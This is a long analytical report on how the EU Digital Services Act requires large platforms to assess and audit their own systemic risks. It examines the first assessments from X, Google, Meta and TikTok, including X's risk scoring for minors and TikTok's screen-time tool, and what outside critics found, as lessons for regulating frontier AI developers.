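# Can mandated self-assessment of systemic risk govern frontier AI developers?

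## What does the law require when it makes a company assess its own risks?

A risk self-assessment duty legally requires a company to identify, analyse and reduce the risks of its own product, and to document how it did so. Governments have long imposed such duties on food processors, chemical plants and banks. The European Union extended them to the internet with the Digital Services Act (DSA), a 2022 law on online intermediaries such as social networks, marketplaces, app stores and search engines. Since 2023 the largest of these services have had to assess the harm they may do to society, take measures against it, and pay an independent auditor to check. Developers of the most capable AI models now have comparable duties under the EU's AI Act and US state laws, so the platforms' experience is useful evidence about this method of regulation.

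Only the European Commission, the EU's executive, can enforce the DSA's special duties for the largest services. Each member state has a DSA regulator, the Digital Services Coordinator. These regulators form the European Board for Digital Services (the Board), which the Commission chairs.

### The yearly cycle

The cycle begins when the Commission designates a service as a very large platform, a term that here includes search engines. Under Article 33 of the DSA (Council of the European Union, 2022), the threshold is 45 million average monthly users in the EU, about a tenth of the population. Anyone who sees content on the service counts as a user, even without an account. Companies report their own numbers, but the Commission can rely on other information, so a company cannot avoid designation by withholding them. The duties start four months after the Commission notifies the company, and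 its first risk assessment is due by then.

Article 34 obliges the company to "diligently identify, analyse and assess" the systemic risks that stem from the design, functioning or use of its service. The law gives no general definition of a systemic risk. It lists four groups:

- the spread of illegal content;
- harm to fundamental rights, such as free expression, privacy and the rights of the child;
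- harm to civic discourse, elections and public security;
- harm to public health, minors and people's physical and mental well-being, together with gender-based violence.

The company must weigh the severity and probability of each risk. It must examine how its algorithms, content moderation, terms and conditions, advertising and data handling affect the risk. It must also consider deliberate manipulation, such as networks of fake accounts, and differences between countries and languages. It must repeat the assessment every year and do an extra one before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on the risks.

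No article sets a scoring scale, a method of measurement, or a maximum acceptable level of risk. Article 34 also does not require companies to consult the groups most affected, though recital 90, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles, encourages companies to test their assumptions with those groups.

The term "systemic risk" came from banking. *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (Hacker, Kasirzadeh and Edwards, 2025) traces its entry into policy to a 1990 report by a committee under Alexandre Lamfalussy, which studied how banks offset their payments to one another across borders. If one bank in such an arrangement fails, its creditors may be unable to meet their own debts, and the losses spread. After the 2008 financial crisis, the EU set up a European Systemic Risk Board to watch for this. The economist George Kaufman defined systemic risk as the risk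 of "breakdowns in an entire system, as opposed to breakdowns in individual parts". Article 34 of the DSA keeps part of this idea, since companies must consider how their services amplify and rapidly spread harmful material. But a marketplace full of counterfeit goods falls under the first group whether or not anything else breaks down as a result, and no company has to study how a rumour moves from its own service to someone else's. The term now covers more kinds of harm but leaves out most of the original account of how failures spread. Hacker and colleagues still judge the DSA better than the AI Act, which ties systemic risk to the capabilities of the most advanced models, although research in finance had concentrated on interactions.

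Once the company has identified its risks, Article 35 requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" mitigations. It lists eleven kinds as examples, none of them compulsory, from redesigning an interface or adjusting a recommender system to age checks and labels on deepfakes. The company must consider how each measure would affect fundamental rights, because deleting more posts to reduce one risk can easily increase another. Whether a measure is proportionate depends partly on the company's means. The Board was supposed to provide guidance, and must publish a yearly report on the most prominent risks and on best practices. Jóźwiak's *The DSA's Systemic Risk Framework* records that researchers at a March 2025 workshop were still waiting for the best-practices report.

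### The audit

At least once a year, an outside auditor examines whether the company has met its obligations. Article 37 requires the company to pay for the audit, and the company also chooses and hires the auditor. The audit covers every duty in the DSA's chapter on due diligence, from complaint handling to advertising archives, so risk assessment and mitigation are two of the many duties it checks.

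The same article limits ties between the auditor and the company. The auditor must not have sold the company other services related to the matters under audit in the previous 12 months, and must promise not to sell any for 12 months afterwards. It may not do these audits for the same company for more than ten consecutive years, and its fee may not depend on the result. Doing the company's ordinary financial audits does not disqualify it.

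The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) later set detailed rules for the audits. The auditor must reach its conclusions with reasonable assurance, which is high confidence short of certainty and the higher of the two levels auditors usually give. The company first hands over a description of its internal controls and the benchmarks it uses to judge its own compliance. For each obligation, the auditor then estimates the risk of reaching a wrong conclusion. It uses that estimate to choose its tests and set the audit criteria, the standards for judging whether the company met the obligation. It must always test the internal controls, but it has to test the algorithms only where it has reasonable doubts or otherwise thinks a test necessary.

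Article 13 of the regulation requires the auditor to examine how the company identified and rated each risk and whether the assessment was appropriate. Article 14 requires the auditor to examine whether the mitigations are effective, partly by comparing the risk before and after them. These requirements are ambitious because they call for substantive review, which checks whether the company's conclusions about risk are right. But the auditor must base its criteria on the company's own benchmarks. This pushes the audit towards process review, which checks whether the company followed a procedure. For example, an auditor judging whether a video app has appropriately rated its effect on teenagers must base its criteria on benchmarks from the app's owner.

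Deloitte, which itself audits platforms, noted in its *Internet Regulation Updater* that the final rules removed any suggestion that auditors could substitute their own criteria for management's, a change that numerous audit providers and platforms had recommended. According to the European Commission's explanatory memorandum to the regulation (2023), auditors said that without benchmarks from the company or a third party, they would struggle to set criteria, results would be hard to compare, and their independence might suffer. The last reason is odd, because the remedy was to use the client's own benchmarks. Some respondents suggested that third parties write the criteria, possibly through standards bodies, and the Commission left that open for later.

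For each obligation, the auditor can reach one of four outcomes. The names of the first three come from Article 8 of the regulation, and the fourth, "disclaimer", is an auditing term.

| Result | What the auditor states | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Positive | The company complied | No recommendations |
| Positive with comments | The company complied, but the auditor has remarks on its benchmarks or suggests improvements that do not alter the conclusion | The auditor makes any recommendations; the company responds within a month |
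| Negative | The company did not comply | The auditor recommends measures and a timetable; the company responds within a month |
| Disclaimer of opinion | The auditor cannot reach a conclusion with reasonable assurance | The auditor explains why |

According to the European Commission's recitals, an auditor should give a "positive with comments" verdict when a company meets its own benchmarks but the auditor has reservations about those benchmarks. The comments should not concern compliance itself. A company can therefore pass against benchmarks that its auditor thinks are poor.

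By contrast, a single negative conclusion makes the overall opinion negative, however many other duties the company has met. If the auditor gives a disclaimer on one duty and positive conclusions on all the rest, the result fits none of the three definitions of an overall opinion, and the regulation requires only that the auditor explain the circumstances.

If a company's audit report is less than positive, it must adopt an audit implementation report within one month of receiving the recommendations, setting out how it will respond. It may decline a recommendation if it gives its reasons and describes any alternative measures it has taken.

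### Publication and the first rounds

Under Article 42, the company must send its risk assessment to the regulators as soon as it is complete. Within three months of receiving the audit report, it must publish that report, the results of the risk assessment, its mitigations and the implementation report. It may remove confidential information, or details that would weaken the security of its service, from the published version if it gives the regulators the full version and its reasons for the removals.

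The first assessments went unpublished for about fifteen months because the deadline for publication runs from the audit. The Commission designated the first 19 services in April 2023, and those companies had to complete their assessments by the end of August 2023. The auditors then had a year to finish, and the companies published the reports in November 2024. Their second yearly assessment had fallen due by then, so public criticism of the first could not have improved the second. In *Researching Systemic Risks under the DSA* (August 2024), AlgorithmWatch complained that outside researchers had much less information than the other parties. It asked the Commission, the national regulators and possibly the platforms for regular details of the work already done. The group thought these updates could determine whether Article 34 worked well in a few years, in many years, or never.

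Article 40 is meant to let outsiders check what companies report against data. Regulators can demand data and explanations of how an algorithm works. Researchers can obtain non-public data if the national regulator in the company's home country vets them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, protect the data and publish their results free of charge. The company has 15 days to ask for a change to the request if it says it lacks the data or that access would endanger security or trade secrets, and the regulator then decides. The further rules needed for this procedure took effect only on 29 October 2025, by which time the first group of companies had reached their third yearly assessment.

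A company that breaches the cycle's requirements can be fined up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover. The Commission fined the marketplace Temu in May 2026.

### Why legislators leave the assessment to the company

*Management-Based Regulation* (Coglianese and Lazer, 2003) describes regulation in which government orders firms to plan by studying their own operations, finding the hazards and choosing the controls. Older forms of regulation prescribe equipment, such as a filter on a chimney, or limit what leaves the chimney and let the factory decide how to meet the limit. The paper's cases come from food safety, industrial safety and environmental protection. Under a management-based rule, a food plant works out where contamination could enter its production line, sets a control at each of those points, monitors the controls and keeps records for the inspector.

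Requiring firms to plan looks attractive when the firms differ and the harm is hard to measure. If firms are much alike, one prescribed technology may suit them all, and if the regulator can measure the harm easily, it can simply limit the harm. Both of these older methods work badly when neither condition holds. The DSA's largest services fit that description fairly well. Marketplaces, pornography sites and search engines have little in common beyond meeting the same user threshold, and there is no agreed measure of damage to civic discourse.

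The company's knowledge and the speed of product changes are both reasons to make the company assess its own risks. It knows how its ranking system behaves, what its internal experiments showed and which features it will launch next month, while the regulator has to ask for this information. A rule about a particular feature can become obsolete as soon as the company redesigns the product, but the EU needs years to amend a law. In a later chapter also called *Management-Based Regulation*, Coglianese and Starobin (2020) add that firms allowed to choose their own measures may achieve the intended result at lower cost.

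Coglianese and Nash, in *Using Public Law to Shape Private Organizations*, describe government's role as that of a "meta-regulator", which directs organisations to regulate themselves and reserves the power to judge whether their internal management is adequate. Coglianese and Lazer (2001), in the working paper that preceded their article, state explicitly that this moves policy choices from the regulator to the firm.

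A firm can satisfy a duty to plan just by producing plans. Writing a report costs a large company little, whereas changing a profitable product may cost it a great deal, and a regulator who reads only the report will have trouble telling whether the company has done more than write it. Coglianese and Nash, who are sympathetic to management-based strategies, concluded in *Management-Based Strategies for Improving Private Sector Environmental Performance* that these strategies can yield positive results, but that the results are unlikely to be significant or reliable enough to make them the mainstay of environmental protection. Inspectors can often measure pollution afterwards, but no such measurement exists for most of the risks in Article 34, so empty compliance would be harder to detect.

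The company also tends to write the standard. Coglianese and Lazer saw that regulators would face ambiguity over what "good management" is. Under the DSA, the company gets the first chance to resolve that ambiguity, because it interprets the four risk groups, picks the method and supplies the benchmarks for the audit. It is unlikely to conclude that its own business model is the risk. Participants in the workshop that Jóźwiak reports feared that a single party, whether platform, regulator or auditor, could gain control over what systemic risk means, and that a narrow early interpretation would be hard to undo.

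Auditing was supposed to correct for this, but the audited company pays the auditor, a familiar weakness of financial audits. The ban on fees that depend on the result removes the most obvious incentive to be lenient, but auditors still want to keep a client that can bring them ten years of annual audits. The choice of auditors is also narrow. *Doing Audits Right?* (Sekwenz, Gsenger and colleagues, 2025) names KPMG, EY and Deloitte as examples of the firms that do this work, and Jóźwiak lists a concentrated audit market among the Commission's difficulties. A rule on rotation may therefore do little more than move clients among the same few firms. The Commission does not have to accept the auditors' findings. Under its own recitals, audits are one source of information among several, and it can still investigate a company that receives a favourable opinion.

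## What did the platforms' first risk assessments contain?

Between 22 November and 4 December 2024, companies published the first risk assessments for 19 of the 25 services that the Commission had designated by then. The 19 included Facebook, TikTok, X, Wikipedia, Booking.com, Apple's App Store and five Google services. The other six were four pornography sites and the marketplaces Temu and Shein, whose reports were due later because the Commission had designated them later (Albert, 2024, *DSA risk assessment reports*).

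The companies published reports for different years. Most released the assessment for the year to August 2023. Booking.com, Zalando and Pinterest also released their 2024 assessments, while Meta, Alibaba (for AliExpress) and Wikipedia released only the 2024 one. On 26 November, when some reports were already out, the Commission said it expected the report for the current year. In *Systemic Risk Assessments Hold Clues for EU Platform Enforcement*, Sullivan (2025) describes this as pressure to publish a year before the text of the law required it. Sullivan runs the Digital Trust & Safety Partnership, an industry body. Google released its 2024 report in January 2025 and labelled it voluntary.

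Snapchat's report was more than 200 pages long. The reports for Facebook, Instagram, TikTok and X were about 90 pages each, and LinkedIn's was fewer than 40. Google covered all five of its services in one document. Nearly all the platforms published PDFs, which are awkward to search and compare by computer. Albert found that only Wikipedia used an ordinary web page.

TikTok and X blacked out parts of their reports. Most of the others had no marked omissions, though outsiders could not tell whether the public versions matched the ones regulators had received. Bernard (2024), in *Reading the Systemic Risk Assessments for Major Speech Platforms*, reviewed five of the reports and thought most of TikTok's cuts reasonable, since they seemed to hide the signals it uses to catch abuse. X cut far more, including whole bullet points, a list of the crises in which it had taken special measures, and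 a table of how often it acted against content in each EU language. It also blacked out how much less reach a post gets when X restricts its visibility, although its *Report Setting Out the Results of Twitter International Unlimited Company Risk Assessment* (2023) gives the average reduction as 81 per cent thirty pages earlier.

### How the companies divided up the risks

Article 34 names four groups of risk, and each company turned them into its own list. Meta split them into seven risks and added an eighth for deceptive and misleading content. Under these it listed 19 problem areas, most of which matched a section of its rules for users, and then 122 individual risks. Google wrote 40 risk statements. Of these, 27 were about fundamental rights, and almost half of the 40 concerned the design and functioning of its services rather than what users post. TikTok and X kept close to the wording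 of the law, and X produced 15 assessments.

The list a platform starts from partly determines which harms its assessment can identify. Because Meta started from its rules, a harm that breaks no rule has no obvious place in its report. Bernard found that the report left out or barely mentioned sleep disruption, beauty filters and users comparing themselves with others. Instagram's report repeated Facebook's almost word for word, and the ratings differed in only three of the 19 problem areas, although the two services have users of different ages and different norms of privacy.

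No company defined systemic risk. According to Sullivan, LinkedIn came closest by borrowing a model from environmental impact assessment to ask which systems, such as political or security systems, a given harm would affect. Wikipedia left out what it regards as its biggest risk, which is that the whole site could be blocked in a country. It did not consider this a systemic risk in the EU or clearly linked to how Wikipedia works.

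The reports generally spent more space on safeguards than on the risks themselves. Scott (2024), in *5 Things to Know about the Digital Services Act's First Risk Assessments*, thought they added little to what the companies' policies and terms of service already told the public. That seems slightly harsh, because the reports contain some operational detail that an outsider would struggle to get elsewhere. In Facebook's report, Meta explained that attackers post known child abuse images to get a victim's account disabled, and that legal restrictions stop it from using its automated classifiers to look for suicide and self-harm content in Facebook groups. TikTok described how a video goes to a human reviewer once it passes a certain number of views. A regulator can use such details to decide what to ask for next, but they do not show how much harm occurs.

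### How a risk gets its score

Most of the companies used a method familiar from corporate risk management. They first estimated the inherent risk, which is how likely and how severe a harm would be without safeguards. They then rated their safeguards to arrive at the residual risk.

The platforms scored risk differently. Google's *Report of Systemic Risk Assessments 2024* (2025) based severity on how many people a harm could affect and whether it was reversible. It gave severity more weight than probability, so a rare, grave harm outranked a common, mild one. X multiplied severity by probability. That alone would have given a rare catastrophe a low score, so X raised any harm of very high severity to at least "high". TikTok rated only the risk that remained after its safeguards.

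Google's services launch with safeguards in place, so nobody has observed their inherent risk, meaning the risk without safeguards, and Google calls its estimate theoretical. A company has to imagine YouTube with no moderation, and its moderators appear to achieve more if it imagines a worse outcome. Google reported that its strongest safeguards generally matched its highest inherent risks, and took this as confirmation that it was putting resources in the right places. The match is weak evidence for that conclusion because Google supplied both sets of ratings.

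### One risk from start to finish: children on X

Of the five reports Bernard read, only X's revealed every score and the scales used, so readers can follow a single risk, such as the one to children's rights and the protection of minors, through the whole assessment.

X begins by listing seven hazards to minors. They may lie about their age, see self-harm content, suffer bullying, or meet groomers who hide behind anonymous accounts. Other users may post pictures that violate minors' privacy. Visible counts of likes and followers may make minors anxious, and the scrolling design may encourage excessive use. X estimated that about 2 per cent of its EU users were minors in January 2023. Two per cent of the roughly 60 million people who logged in would be about 1.2 million children. Readers cannot check the estimate because the report does not explain how X made it. X relied on users to state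 their own date of birth, so the figure may miss children who claimed to be adults.

X next scored probability on a scale from 1, meaning that an incident may occur within a year, to 5, meaning that it happens on X every day. X chose 3, "possible", which means that an incident may occur within a month, but gave no count of incidents with the score. The same score covers all seven hazards, so it is unclear which of them X had in mind. It was probably not excessive scrolling, since some of the million or so minors on the service presumably scroll for too long every day, which would score a 5.

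For severity, X combines three scores. Scope, meaning how grave the harm is, counts for 50 per cent; scale, the number of people affected, for 40 per cent; and remediability, the difficulty of undoing the harm, for 10 per cent. X gave 4 for scope, 3 for scale and 5 for remediability, the worst possible score, which means that no remedy can restore the child's earlier state. The weighted average is

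0.5 × 4 + 0.4 × 3 + 0.1 × 5 = 3.7

and X evidently rounded this to 4, "high severity". A reader can check the sum but not the three scores that went into it, because the assessment cites no survey, study or set of cases to support them.

Multiplying probability by severity gives an inherent risk of 3 × 4 = 12 out of 25, which X calls "medium". X then converts the 12 to a 3 on a five-point scale to combine it with a score for safeguards.

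The report lists ten safeguards for minors, including hiding sensitive media from users known to be under age, closing direct messages by default and banning the promotion of self-harm. X scores safeguards from 1 (best) to 5 (worst) and gave these a 2, or "managed", which it defines as "sufficiently defined, documented and regularly managed", with a set process for using feedback. This score describes how well a company runs its procedures. The report gives no figure for any of the ten safeguards' effects on children, so readers cannot tell whether, for example, the age gate keeps self-harm posts away from a 14-year-old who gave a false birthday.

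The residual risk is 3 × 2 = 6, which counts as "low". X defines a low risk as one that is likely to be reversible and affects few people, but it gave this same harm the worst score for reversibility.

X named one remaining risk, which was that it had no product feature to reduce excessive use and that this might harm minors' well-being. Its safeguards therefore did not address the scrolling hazard, yet the overall rating was still low. The measures it planned specifically for fundamental rights and for well-being included campaigns to raise awareness of mental health resources, but no visible plan to limit scrolling or screen time.

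The result is sensitive to judgments that only X could make. If the harm occurs daily, the probability is 5 and the inherent risk is 20, which is "critical". With the same safeguards, the residual risk would be 10, or "medium". If X had also rated its safeguards one step worse, as "defined", the residual risk would have been 15, or "high". Under X's formula, a risk with "managed" safeguards can never be rated above "medium", however high the inherent risk, so good documentation can limit the rating.

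In the same report, X gave child sexual abuse material the maximum inherent risk score of 25. It scored its safeguards at 2.5, although the published scale has only whole numbers, which produced a residual risk of 12.5, or "medium". Terrorist content had the same inherent risk but a safeguard score of 3, so its residual risk was 15, or "high". A score of 3 would have put child abuse material in the "high" category as well. The summary table marks the 2.5 with an asterisk but does not explain it. X also gave no reason for scoring the gravity of harm at 4 for child abuse material and 5 for the sale of illegal goods. In its assessment of human dignity, X multiplied a probability of 5 by a severity of 4 and got 15. This is probably a slip, because the summary table gives a lower severity that fits the result.

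Of the 15 residual risks it assessed, X rated two as high (terrorist content, and elections and civic discourse), eight as medium and five as low. It asked readers not to use the results for any other regulatory purpose or in litigation. X deserves some credit for showing how it reached its ratings, because outsiders could not have found these problems otherwise. Google's scoring may be better or worse than X's.

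### The reports side by side

The entries below for Facebook, TikTok and YouTube come mainly from Bernard's reading, and those for X and Google Shopping from the companies' own reports. Google Shopping, where merchants list their products, represents the marketplaces.

| Service and year of report | Risks listed | Scores shown | Data given | Outside consultation | Tests of mitigations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
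| Facebook, 2024 | 122, in 19 problem areas | Inherent and residual ratings by problem area | Some statistics among long descriptions of tools | Outside partners in election work; Meta's own teams assessed the risks | Limits and areas for improvement, in words |
| TikTok, 2023 | The law's list, with illegal content subdivided | A priority tier for each risk; severity and probability in inconsistent wording | Data points for each risk, with a few redactions | Listed for each risk | A simulation of a live-streamed mass shooting |
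| YouTube, 2023 | Up to 37 of Google's 40 | No table; phrases such as "one of the higher" ratings | Scattered figures, mostly on removals | A list in an annex; two consultancies helped design the method | Reductions in risk described in words |
| X, 2023 | 15 | All, including the components of severity | Many figures blacked out | Meetings and partner organisations | A few effects on activity, such as 70 per cent less spam in direct messages |
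| Google Shopping, 2024 | Google's shared list of 42 | The most important risks, in words | Method draws on Google's transparency reports | Google's shared list | An estimate of "preparedness" based on existing measures |

Snapchat's report is harder to compare with these because the most detailed comparison covers a later round. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Measuring Risk II* (2026) examines the 2025 assessments of Snapchat and YouTube alongside evidence from American lawsuits. The institute found that both companies had extensive internal data on how people behaved and whether safeguards worked, but their assessments largely described policies, features and processes.

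Few of the safeguards in the first reports came with any kind of test. One of the better examples was TikTok's simulation of a live-streamed mass shooting. None had occurred on the platform, so the company worked through how its systems would respond and how they should. X's figures mostly measure activity on the service. Falls in spam and in the reach of abusive posts are welcome, but they don't show whether fewer people were harmed. YouTube's report included some unflattering numbers. The company prioritises reports of bad videos from trained outsiders because ordinary users' reports seldom lead to action, yet the trained reporters accounted for only 0.6 per cent of the videos removed in the first quarter of 2023.

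The effect of consultation is also hard to judge from a list of meetings. X listed a French observatory on online hate, an international network of anti-hate groups and a two-day visit by Commission officials to its San Francisco headquarters, but did not connect any of these conversations to a particular score. Google went a little further in 2024, stating that it had recorded outsiders' views next to each risk statement, but these records are not in the public report. Google also hosted a two-day forum in Brussels in June 2024, where companies, academics and civil society groups discussed risk assessment. It paid for the venue and participants' travel, with some help from TikTok. Critics were able to speak at the forum, but readers cannot find out whether any of them persuaded a company to raise a score.

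Some of these differences come from the lack of instructions. The Knight-Georgetown Institute's *Systemic Risk Assessment under the Digital Services Act* (2025) found little uniformity in the absence of formal guidance from the Commission, and a noticeable lack of specific metrics. But Google hardly needed guidance to publish a table of its own scores.

### What changed in 2024 and 2025

Google kept the same method in 2024 and expanded its list of risk statements from 40 to 42. It rechecked its ratings for consistency across its services, and could now use the figures that the DSA requires it to publish twice a year. It raised its ratings of some inherent risks because of generative AI, elections and wars, but concluded that residual risk had fallen overall. The report describes the main risks in words, so readers cannot tell how far any of them fell, or whether Google had just rated its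 safeguards more generously.

The list of new measures is more concrete. YouTube introduced a tool for creators to label realistic altered or AI-generated video. It also offered optional training to users who had received a warning, and the warning would expire after 90 days if they completed it. Google Shopping improved its checks on merchants' identities. It is hard to tell which of these measures Google would have taken anyway. Bernard had the same difficulty with the first reports, where companies often described a planned measure as something they would "continue" to do.

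Google's 2025 report has the same six steps, from classifying risks to reporting results. The section on Google Search has a new passage about AI Overviews, the AI-written summaries that appear with search results.

In early 2025, Meta was planning to move away from professional fact-checking towards a system in which users add notes to misleading posts. Sullivan reports that Meta prepared the risk assessment required before such a change, in addition to its yearly assessments, and gave it to the Commission.

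TikTok's and X's later reports changed less where the first ones had been weakest. TikTok stated in its first report that it could not analyse each fundamental right in detail. By the third round it rated the residual risk to fundamental rights as "Medium", but ECNL (2026), a legal group that works on civic freedoms, found no substantive information on how TikTok had reached that rating. X still defined inherent risk as "a function of probability and severity".

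## What did outside critics find in the assessments?

The main outside reviews of the DSA's risk assessments came from campaign groups and researchers who wanted the assessments to succeed and were disappointed by them. The DSA Civil Society Coordination Group's *Initial Analysis on the First Round of Risk Assessments Reports* (2025) examined the first reports from Google, Meta, TikTok and X for useful practices, attention to product design, claims that outsiders could verify, and signs of consultation. The Knight-Georgetown Institute published its conclusions about the first round in May 2025, building on its longer *Advancing Platform Accountability*, which compared reports from Snapchat, YouTube, Instagram and others with research on how particular product features harm users.

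Two reviews cover later rounds. ECNL's *Five Critical Lessons from Three Years of DSA Risk Assessments* (2026) examines reports on Facebook, Instagram, TikTok, X and YouTube. It covers only fundamental rights and judges the reports against recommendations that ECNL wrote in 2023 with Access Now, another digital rights group. *From First to Second Iteration* (2026), by the Civil Liberties Union for Europe (Liberties) and the European Partnership for Democracy, focuses on elections and civic discourse. It uses four benchmarks and a five-point scale to rate the reports that Meta, Google, LinkedIn, TikTok and X published in November 2025.

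The reviewers largely agree, but their findings are not fully independent. ECNL belongs to the Coordination Group, and its reading of the first round informed the group's analysis. All the reviewers also relied on the public reports, so the Commission may have seen evidence that they did not.

### Bad users and risky designs

Companies mostly described risk as coming from people with bad intentions who misuse a service. The typical threat was a propagandist with fake accounts or an adult looking for children to groom, and the typical safeguard was a rule against such people and a system for catching them. The reviewers objected that a platform can also do harm when everyone on it obeys the rules, such as when a teenager watches lawful dieting videos for three hours because the app keeps offering more of them.

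X's first report listed no safeguard against excessive scrolling by minors, and the Coordination Group found the same gap for users in general. X linked heavy use to depression and self-harm, but the safeguard it cited was a ban on promoting suicide or self-harm. Nearly all of Snapchat's seven pages on well-being concern harmful content. Snapchat presented disappearing messages purely as a benefit and did not properly assess "streaks", the counters that reward friends for messaging each other every day. The Knight-Georgetown Institute cited research linking streaks to compulsive use.

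TikTok's 2023 report and Instagram's 2024 report do not discuss how beauty filters may affect young people's body image, although both companies have moved to restrict some filters. Pinterest, by contrast, explains in its report that it blocks such filters because they can change how teenagers think about themselves.

YouTube also did better than most. It named the risk that its features "stimulate behavioral addictions in children" and listed break reminders, bedtime reminders and a children's app with autoplay turned off. Google had no more guidance than the others, so the companies that left the subject out can't fully blame unclear instructions.

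Meta explained that it treats physical and mental well-being as a factor in every risk area. That is defensible in principle, since overuse can contribute to many harms, but the phrase "problematic use" appears only once in Facebook's 95-page assessment, as background to a safeguard. TikTok and X played the issue down by saying that minors are not their main users. Even if true, this would not remove the duty, and X's own estimate implied that more than a million minors use its service.

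The political effects of a platform's design are harder to judge. In 2021, when X was still called Twitter, its researchers compared the ranked timeline with a chronological one in seven countries. Ranking amplified political posts, and mainstream right-wing parties gained at least as much as left-wing ones, often substantially more. X's risk assessment cites this study as evidence that it is difficult to show that recommender systems cause political bias. This is reasonable, because measuring amplification does not show what causes it. But X offered no newer research, although it was in the best position to do it.

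### Do the safeguards work?

Figures in later reports still often didn't measure whether a safeguard works. In 2025 X stated that users had appealed against about 2 per cent of the labels it attaches to posts to restrict their reach, and that it had reversed the label in 1 per cent of those appeals. It inferred that the labels were roughly 99 per cent accurate. At those rates, 100,000 labelled posts would lead to 2,000 appeals and 20 reversals, so the 99 per cent is the share of appeals that X itself rejected. It leaves out the 98,000 posts whose labels were not appealed, as well as any posts that X should have labelled but missed. ECNL added that X used this one type of label to support a much broader claim that its measures were "robust and proactive".

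TikTok relied on the number of videos it removed before anyone reported them. That number rises when moderation improves, but also when people upload more illegal videos or the company removes more lawful ones by mistake.

ECNL also compared the risk assessments with the companies' transparency reports. In the first half of 2025, YouTube reversed 247,357 of the 483,750 moderation decisions that users complained about, or 51 per cent. TikTok reinstated about 1.3 million items after roughly 3 million complaints, or 43 per cent. It also reported that its automated moderation was more than 98 per cent accurate. TikTok's two percentages can both be correct, since users mostly appeal when they think the company is wrong, and human moderators may have made some of the mistakes. But neither company's risk assessment discussed why it had reversed so many decisions or what this meant for free expression.

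American lawsuits have revealed some of the internal data missing from the assessments. According to one filing, an internal Instagram survey found that nearly 20 per cent of users aged 13 to 15 had received unwanted sexually explicit content within a week, and 13 per cent had experienced an unwanted sexual advance. New Mexico's complaint against Snap quotes an employee's view that the 10,000 reports of sextortion (blackmail with intimate images) the company received each month were probably "a small fraction of this abuse". These figures come from the companies' opponents in court and are not specific to the EU. But unlike a list of privacy settings, they measure what happens to users.

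### TikTok's screen-time tool

TikTok's first assessment lists a tool for managing daily screen time among its protections for minors. The company gave no evidence that the tool reduced use, and the Knight-Georgetown Institute noted that the auditor had not considered whether it did.

TikTok had in fact tested it. In October 2024 a group of American states sued the company after 14 attorneys general investigated it for more than two years. The Kentucky attorney general's office redacted its complaint so poorly that journalists at Kentucky Public Radio could copy and paste the hidden text. *States probed TikTok for years* (Allyn, Goodman and Kerr, 2024) described about 30 pages of this confidential material, which a judge has since sealed.

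By default, the tool prompted teenagers after 60 minutes of use in a day. In TikTok's tests, their average daily use fell by 1.4 per cent, from about 108.5 minutes to about 107, which was still about 47 minutes beyond the prompt. TikTok measured the tool's success by whether it was "improving public trust in the TikTok platform via media coverage". A project manager said, "Our goal is not to reduce the time spent." TikTok released and promoted the tool anyway and, according to the complaint, did not revisit the issue.

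A TikTok spokesman replied that the complaint cherry-picked misleading quotations and took outdated documents out of context, and he cited default screen-time limits as one of the company's voluntary safety features. The public has seen only what Kentucky's lawyers selected, and a small average effect could hide a large one among the few teenagers who wanted to stop. TikTok could settle both points by publishing the tests.

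The case matters for the DSA because the assessment gave readers no way to tell a strong safeguard from a nearly useless one. The European Commission later used internal data to reach a similar view of TikTok's time-management tools. In *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), it described the tools as easy to dismiss and said TikTok's assessment had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how long minors spend on the app at night and how often users open it. According to Euronews' *TikTok's addictive design breaches EU law, Commission says* (2026), TikTok called the findings "categorically false and entirely meritless" and argued that it offers several tools because experts agree on no single approach to screen time.

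### Reasons for saying little

Platforms say they leave out this kind of evidence because it may reveal trade secrets or help people evade the safeguards, and because the DSA does not explicitly require it.

The first reason is sometimes valid. Spammers, for instance, would benefit from knowing exactly which signals a spam filter uses. The Coordination Group accepted this for some data and listed many disclosures that would avoid most of the problem. For example, a company could sort the factors in its recommender system into four bands of importance and give the exact weights only to its auditor. It could also publish how often minors see unsuitable content and the average time they spend on the service, which probably wouldn't help an attacker.

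The group's answer to the second reason was weaker. It argued that users' trust, which one of the DSA's recitals names as an aim, requires proof. But an aim in a recital does not oblige a company to publish a particular figure. If the Commission wants the same evidence from every company, it will probably have to ask for it.

Sullivan, who speaks from the industry's side, acknowledged that companies write the reports defensively because they expect other governments, litigants and campaigners to read them. If TikTok had admitted in its assessment that the tool barely worked, for example, Kentucky's lawyers could have quoted the admission.

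Even so, Sullivan praised Apple's account of how the App Store works for both users and developers, which most users would not otherwise see. Broughton Micova (2024), in *Evaluating systemic risk management under the DSA*, found that the documents "do not tell us much" overall, but expected them to help researchers decide which internal data to request. But the Coordination Group found that the vast majority of the data in the reports it read was already public, and suspected that companies had reused old material instead of doing new assessments.

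### Countries, languages and consultation

ECNL found no report that systematically addressed differences between countries and languages. Companies publish how many moderators work in each EU language, but seldom consider whether speakers of some languages face greater risks. In October 2025 X had no moderator for 13 of the EU's 24 official languages, and several platforms had none for Maltese or Irish. The counts are only a rough guide, since few people may post in Irish. But companies also ignored languages that many people in the EU speak but that aren't official EU languages, such as Arabic, Catalan, Romani, Turkish and Ukrainian. TikTok said it takes local differences into account, yet its 2023 report had case studies of only France and Spain.

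A safeguard may also be available in only some countries. The Coordination Group described an experiment in which campaigners simulated a 13-year-old in Ireland watching videos about eating disorders on YouTube for the first time. A third of the videos YouTube then recommended contained harmful material about eating disorders. YouTube lists panels directing people to professional help as one of its safeguards, but they appeared in just two of the 27 EU countries.

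Critics also found little consultation. For the first assessments, the companies consulted none of the nearly 200 organisations and researchers in the Coordination Group and two allied networks. ECNL found that later reports mentioned meetings but rarely described what anyone had said. Facebook named the topics it had collected feedback on. X listed a few civil society groups among many governments and police forces, and TikTok cited its attendance at RightsCon, a conference on human rights and technology.

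Groups that were left out have an interest in complaining, and a company could hardly meet all 200. Failing to respond to published research is harder to excuse, because a response requires no meeting. According to ECNL, the companies' reports did not address Amnesty's findings on how TikTok's feed affects children or the Polish group Panoptykon's findings on Facebook's recommender system.

### Did later reports answer the criticism?

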